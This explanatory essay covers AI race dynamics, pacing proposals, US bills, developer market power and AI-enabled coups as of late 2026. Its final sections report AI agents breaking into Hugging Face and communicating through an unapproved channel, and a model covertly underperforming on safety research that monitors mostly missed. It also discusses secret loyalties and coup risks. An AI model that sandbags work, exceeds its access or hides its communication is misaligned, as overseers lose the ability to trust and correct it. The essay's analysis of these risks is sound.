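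The argument about China also does not justify a race between American companies. The US could stay ahead of China whether Anthropic or OpenAI came first, and if both slowed down by the same amount, neither would lose ground to the other.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the four assumptions at first and argue that racing is still a bad idea. They list five kinds of catastrophe: AI seizing power, people misusing AI, a war to stop a rival from building it, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of control to machines. Getting AI to follow its makers' intentions addresses only the first. To illustrate with invented numbers, five independent risks of 5% each give a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe. If racing doubles each risk, that chance rises to 41%.

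Several of these risks call for laws or agreements between countries, which take time however good the technology is. Racing also undermines technical safety work. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that find a model dangerous are also of little use if the developer can't stop without falling too far behind.

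They then question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. A country a few steps behind might be able to defend itself, steal the leader's models or sabotage its project. They model all this by lowering the two payoffs from racing in a conventional prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for a player | As advocates of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
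| Races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With their numbers, racing is exactly as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a player with any doubt about its rival should still race. They warn readers not to take the numbers too literally, but this result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

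Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that one player's choice affects the other's. Suppose that a country's holding back raises the chance that its rival also holds back from 20% to 60%. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4. If the chance rises only to 40%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing is better. The choice therefore depends mainly on how much influence a country has over its rival. They propose increasing that influence through agreements with inspections and penalties, and perhaps through threats of sabotage, though they worry about escalation. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

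In 2025 some observers thought there was no race to AGI yet. Governments were investing little in it, researchers moved freely between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. These observers feared that talk of a race would start one. By late 2026 American officials and developers described themselves as racing. China's best models were still open for anyone to download, which seems inconsistent with pursuing a decisive advantage.

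### Calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026 many people inside the leading companies asked for outside help to stop racing. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped "under the same conditions". On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

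In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Curi and colleagues report that two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

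Amodei published his first essay on pacing that month. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had then. He now thought the extra time would be useful, and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of development, and those countries would then seek an agreement with China while keeping controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second is legally difficult without the government's help, and the third depends on the Chinese government.

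Some of this has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. The US has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Fourteen days or ninety

The November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait.

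Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors who had just bought shares in the company. Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

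In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and all progress stops during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei says he wants. Both totals overstate the delay, because people and older models would keep working during each wait.

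Häggström thinks that anyone who might be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever competitors do. Amodei rejects such demands, saying that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that others copy, which he calls a "race to the top", rather than to build powerful AI before careless rivals do. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

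The two-developer game helps explain the short wait. A company that waits alone bears the full burden, while its rivals share the benefit. But Anthropic's gesture seems rather small, because waiting 14 days is unlikely to lose it the lead. Rivals can therefore learn little from the wait about whether Anthropic would accept a longer delay.

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he didn't think the company's earlier proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A law that applied equally to everyone could protect whoever was already ahead. That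 is a reason to examine the law's details, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, and Anthropic's researchers seem to fear it sincerely.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI anticipated a race to build AGI. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

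If OpenAI kept the promise, the race would have one fewer competitor at its most dangerous moment. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn think this kind of commitment can reduce risk, but nobody can enforce OpenAI's. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it can always believe that it is ahead.

The condition is now more likely to be met. Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, which is above one half, but his estimate covers all developers together and uses an easier definition than OpenAI's. The charter was still in place in September 2026, but in December OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google as before, so it had not acted on its promise with either.

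### Bills in Congress

A law could change American companies' incentives in a way that promises can't, because each company would know that the others had to slow down too. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but only a few would limit the pace of AI development, and none of those had become law by early December.

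Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

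After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A more drastic bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

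Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which Parekh notes may improve the chances of some of these bills. But the Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules, and a law that applied only to American companies would not slow Chinese ones. Legislation might also come too late. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if the act passed in January.

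## Concentration of power in one company or group

A developer could gain a dangerous amount of power long before it could dominate the world. It could control a market that most other businesses depend on, or have so much influence over a government that officials rarely act against its wishes. In the worst case, a small group could use the developer's AI to seize the government. A developer needs only a modest lead to gain market power, and the leading developers may already have some. Seizing a government would take AI that is far more capable than today's and reliably does what the group tells it.

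### Market power

A company has market power if it can charge well above its costs without losing most of its customers. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1%. Its most profitable price is

price = cost of one more sale × ε / (ε − 1)

If customers can switch to a similar model in an afternoon and ε is 10, that price is 11% above the cost. If they have built their business around one model and ε is 2, the price is double the cost.

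In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). A private sale of shares brought the total to $107.3 billion. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
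| Growth from the previous quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion (funding round not complete) |

The revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cautions that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The figure for OpenAI's loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

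Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of it, slightly more than a year's revenue, is due before September 2027. Contracts like these secure chips that rivals then can't buy, but they also make the company dependent on fast growth and patient investors.

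Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that access to capital now protects the leaders from competition. He expects Anthropic and Google to pull away from OpenAI, since Anthropic can raise money on the stock market and Google owns its chips, data centres, models and ways of reaching customers. He reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on connecting their software to language models. American antitrust authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. Anthropic's share alone contributes 3,025 to that total, and the authorities' 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

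That share probably overstates Anthropic's position, because it comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and leaves out much of the AI that Google sells as part of other products. Moonshot is about three months behind with far less money, which is hard to reconcile with Pejic's claim that cash often translates directly into better models.

The opposing view is that cheap open-weight models limit both developers' prices and their power. If a free model is only a few months behind, a developer can charge extra only for what that lead is worth to customers. There is some evidence for this view. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47% amid competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese, and OpenAI regained ground partly by cutting prices. A quarterly loss of $10.9 billion would also be unusual for a company with a secure monopoly,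 though a company trying to build one might incur such a loss.

Open-weight models seem to limit prices, but they are a weaker check on power. They are available only while their makers choose to publish them, and anyone who wants to run thousands of copies still needs a data centre. They also do not stop a developer from keeping its best model for its own use.

Control can also be concentrated inside a company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the votes and no right to profits. The company warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A separate trust, currently with four trustees, elects most of the board. Eleven people therefore have the final say over a company worth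 $1.5 trillion. The arrangement helps protect Anthropic's safety mission from investors who want only profit, but it also means a great deal depends on those eleven. Google and Amazon own non-voting shares, so one of the two companies in Pejic's race is a part-owner of the other.

### Influence over a government

A company can gain influence over a government without bribing or threatening anyone. AI spending is lifting the US economy, so officials have a reason to avoid rules that might cause a slump. Governments also rely on developers for knowledge, as the NSA did with the December cryptography findings. A ministry that has rebuilt its work around one company's models will find it hard to switch, just as a business would.

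Whether such influence is harmful depends on how the company uses it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its contract's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. According to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to give up Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

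When Anthropic objected to mass surveillance, it was a private company telling an elected government how to defend the country, and also one of the few institutions in a position to refuse. A less scrupulous company with the same power could use it to demand favours.

### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a long-standing check on seizing power, the need for many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. If AI could do their jobs, a small group wouldn't need their cooperation.

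The number of people makes a very large difference. If a plan needs N people, and each independently refuses with probability r, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − r)^N

If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone complies is 0.004% for 1,000 people and 82% for 20. This overstates the difference, because real plots can survive some refusals and soldiers often join whichever side they expect to win. But a thousand copies of one AI model would probably all comply or all refuse, depending on how a few people had trained the model.

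Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main risk factors:

- **AI that is loyal to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** People at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which governments and armies would then adopt without knowing about it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control capabilities that nobody else has, or even knows about. This becomes more likely once AI does most of the research, because fewer employees need to know what the company has built.

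Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards to restore other people's ability to block a coup. Developers would publish rules for how their models behave, including a rule against helping with coups, and let independent auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. No individual could use the strongest models without oversight, and several independent institutions would have access to them. Armies would require their AI systems to obey the law and would divide control over them. The three researchers want companies and governments to agree on these safeguards early, while nobody knows who would otherwise end up in control.

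One objection is that AI can't yet replace the people a coup would depend on. The robots of 2026 need supervision, and an army or a tax office still stops working if its staff stay at home. This is a good reason not to expect such a coup soon, but it does little to weaken the argument, which is about what happens once AI can replace them.

A group that relied on AI to seize power would also need the AI to hand that power over afterwards. It couldn't easily use people to keep the AI in check, because the plan was to do without them. So anyone who thinks advanced AI will be hard to control should worry less about a successful coup and more about an attempted one that leaves the AI in charge.

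A harder problem is that somebody has to decide which orders the safeguards should treat as illegitimate. In a disputed election, both sides say the law supports them. If the developer writes the rules, it gains influence over the armed forces of every country that uses its models, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about this. Legislatures and courts have a better claim to write the rules, but so far they have mostly left that to the companies.

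### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI's founders were discussing the danger of an AI dictatorship nine years ago. Emails OpenAI has published show that by early 2017 they realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, thought AGI was possible with less than $10 billion of hardware, about a ninetieth of what Anthropic has now committed to spend. To raise the money, they considered creating a for-profit company, and then had to decide who would control it.

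In September 2017 Sutskever told Elon Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*. He wrote in the same email that OpenAI's goal was partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis would create one. Sutskever and Greg Brockman shared that worry, but they didn't want Musk to be able to create one either.

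Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they also had not been able to fully trust Sam Altman's judgments during the negotiations, and that they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied that this was "the final straw", according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

The founders wrote these emails in private, long before anyone could sell AGI to investors, so they are good evidence that some developers took the risk seriously. But people negotiating over control of a company have a reason to make each other's ambitions sound dangerous. The emails also show only what the founders feared, not how likely it was to happen.

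A later dispute at OpenAI shows how employees can limit the power of a company's leaders. In November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. A company whose AI did most of the work could ignore such a threat.

### Whether a company could defy its own state

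If a developer tried to defy its government, the government would start with nearly all the physical advantages. Data centres are enormous buildings at known addresses. They take electricity from grids that the state regulates, and their chips come through a supply chain that governments already control with export licences. The police can arrest a company's managers. To escape the government's control, a developer would have to build its own power plants, factories and defences, as would a single company trying to outgrow the rest of the world.

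The government may be slow to notice what is happening and to agree on what to do. It could cut off a data centre's electricity within hours of deciding to, but developers can keep finished models private for months, and a very fast intelligence explosion could be over before officials agreed that it had begun. Dario Amodei has proposed putting evaluators inside the companies as part of pacing AI development, which would also help the government notice sooner.

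In a democracy, the law also protects companies from the government. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation, and in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled it unlawful. She found that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit with a genuine fear of sabotage.

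The ruling is reassuring for anyone worried about a government taking over AI by intimidation. But it also means that officials with good reason to fear a developer would need time to gather evidence and follow a legal process.

A developer is more likely to gain political power by working with part of the government than by fighting all of it. A president who wanted to escape the control of courts and elections could supply legal authority and armed force, and a friendly company could supply the AI. The state's advantages over the company would not protect against this, because the president and the company would be working together.

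### Nationalisation and joint projects

Some people want to end private ownership of AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't own it. Adam Thierer replies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, jobs and similar concerns.

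A government can also buy part of a company and leave its managers in place. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for welcoming federal stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. A stake is much milder than nationalisation, but it gives the government a financial reason to favour the company it is supposed to regulate.

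Nationalisation would move power to the government without spreading it out, because the same people would then command both the army and the best AI. Elections and courts are stronger checks on a government than shareholders are on a company, but they work only as long as officials and soldiers respect them, and AI could make those people less necessary. A nationalised project would therefore need the safeguards against coups at least as much as a private one.

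Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers what would happen if the first AGI project gained a decisive advantage. The project's governing board would probably decide what the AI should do wherever its written principles were unclear or needed changing. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board could end up running a de facto world government, and it would give that power back only if it chose to.

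Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up in this position, because its government is stronger and can monitor it or take it over. Forethought expects the government to intervene anyway, perhaps hastily and without its allies. A single government would face fewer constraints, though other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model. A coalition would be the hardest to resist, because it would have more military power and could include the entire chip supply chain.

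Even so, Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition, because its members could oppose any one of them that became authoritarian. It suggests that a group of democracies sign a temporary agreement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Votes would depend on each country's size, because with one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The votes would also be fixed in advance, so a country couldn't gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get a large share of the benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, because they might otherwise steal the model or attack the project.

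The weakest part of Forethought's argument is its case for leaving most countries out. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to 100 million people with a say is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. That makes excluding most of humanity seem minor, but the people excluded are unlikely to agree, and some of their governments have nuclear weapons. Forethought also makes the more practical argument that the United States wouldn't join a global democracy, but it might not join a coalition of democracies either while its own companies are ahead.

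### Whether the developer would hold the power

All of this assumes that the AI does what its controllers want, and two cases from 2026 cast doubt on that. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against their developer's wishes. METR's investigation in August found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

In November OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI called it capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

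Neither case shows an AI trying to take power from people, but both are a problem for anyone who plans to rule through AI, because they would depend on work that nobody can check. Safeguards against coups have a similar problem, since monitors that miss half-hearted coding could easily miss a secret loyalty that an AI acts on only in a crisis.

GPT-6 Astra also offers some hope, since a model with scruples might refuse to help with a coup. But a hidden refusal is a poor safeguard, because nobody can predict which orders the model will undermine or correct it when its scruples are mistaken. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks.

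If developers learn to make AI fully obedient, the AI is less likely to take power for itself, but whoever gives it orders becomes more powerful. Training it to obey only lawful orders would help with both dangers, provided people could agree on what is lawful and verify the training.

### One winner or many

A world with many developers avoids a single winner, but gives more people the chance to cause a disaster. If each of n developers has a yearly probability p of misusing a dangerous system or losing control of it, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in t years is

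1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

To compare the two, let p be 2%, and add a one-off 20% chance that a sole winner abuses its position. The last row assumes that the other developers' AI stops nine out of ten disasters. All these numbers are invented.

| | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 22% | 35% |
| Ten developers | 18% | 87% |
| Ten developers with good defences | 2% | 18% |

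The comparison depends a great deal on whether defenders can stop attacks. In cybersecurity they often can, because a company can use AI to find and fix its own weaknesses. It's much harder to stop a new disease that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. A race between the developers could also raise p.

The table gives all the harms equal weight, though some would be worse than others. The world might recover from a serious accident at one of ten developers. A dictatorship with an obedient AI army might never end, because the army wouldn't change sides and the ruler wouldn't need the population's work. An accident that killed everyone would also be permanent.

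Open-weight models make it harder for a small group to have exclusive access to powerful AI, but their makers can't recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. Giving several independent institutions access to the strongest models without publishing the weights would keep some of that protection against exclusive access, with less risk.

At the end of 2026, the world is closer to having many developers than one, but that could change without an intelligence explosion. If OpenAI's losses became too large for its investors, as Pejic's argument suggests they might, a merger or a collapse could reduce the three leading American developers to two.
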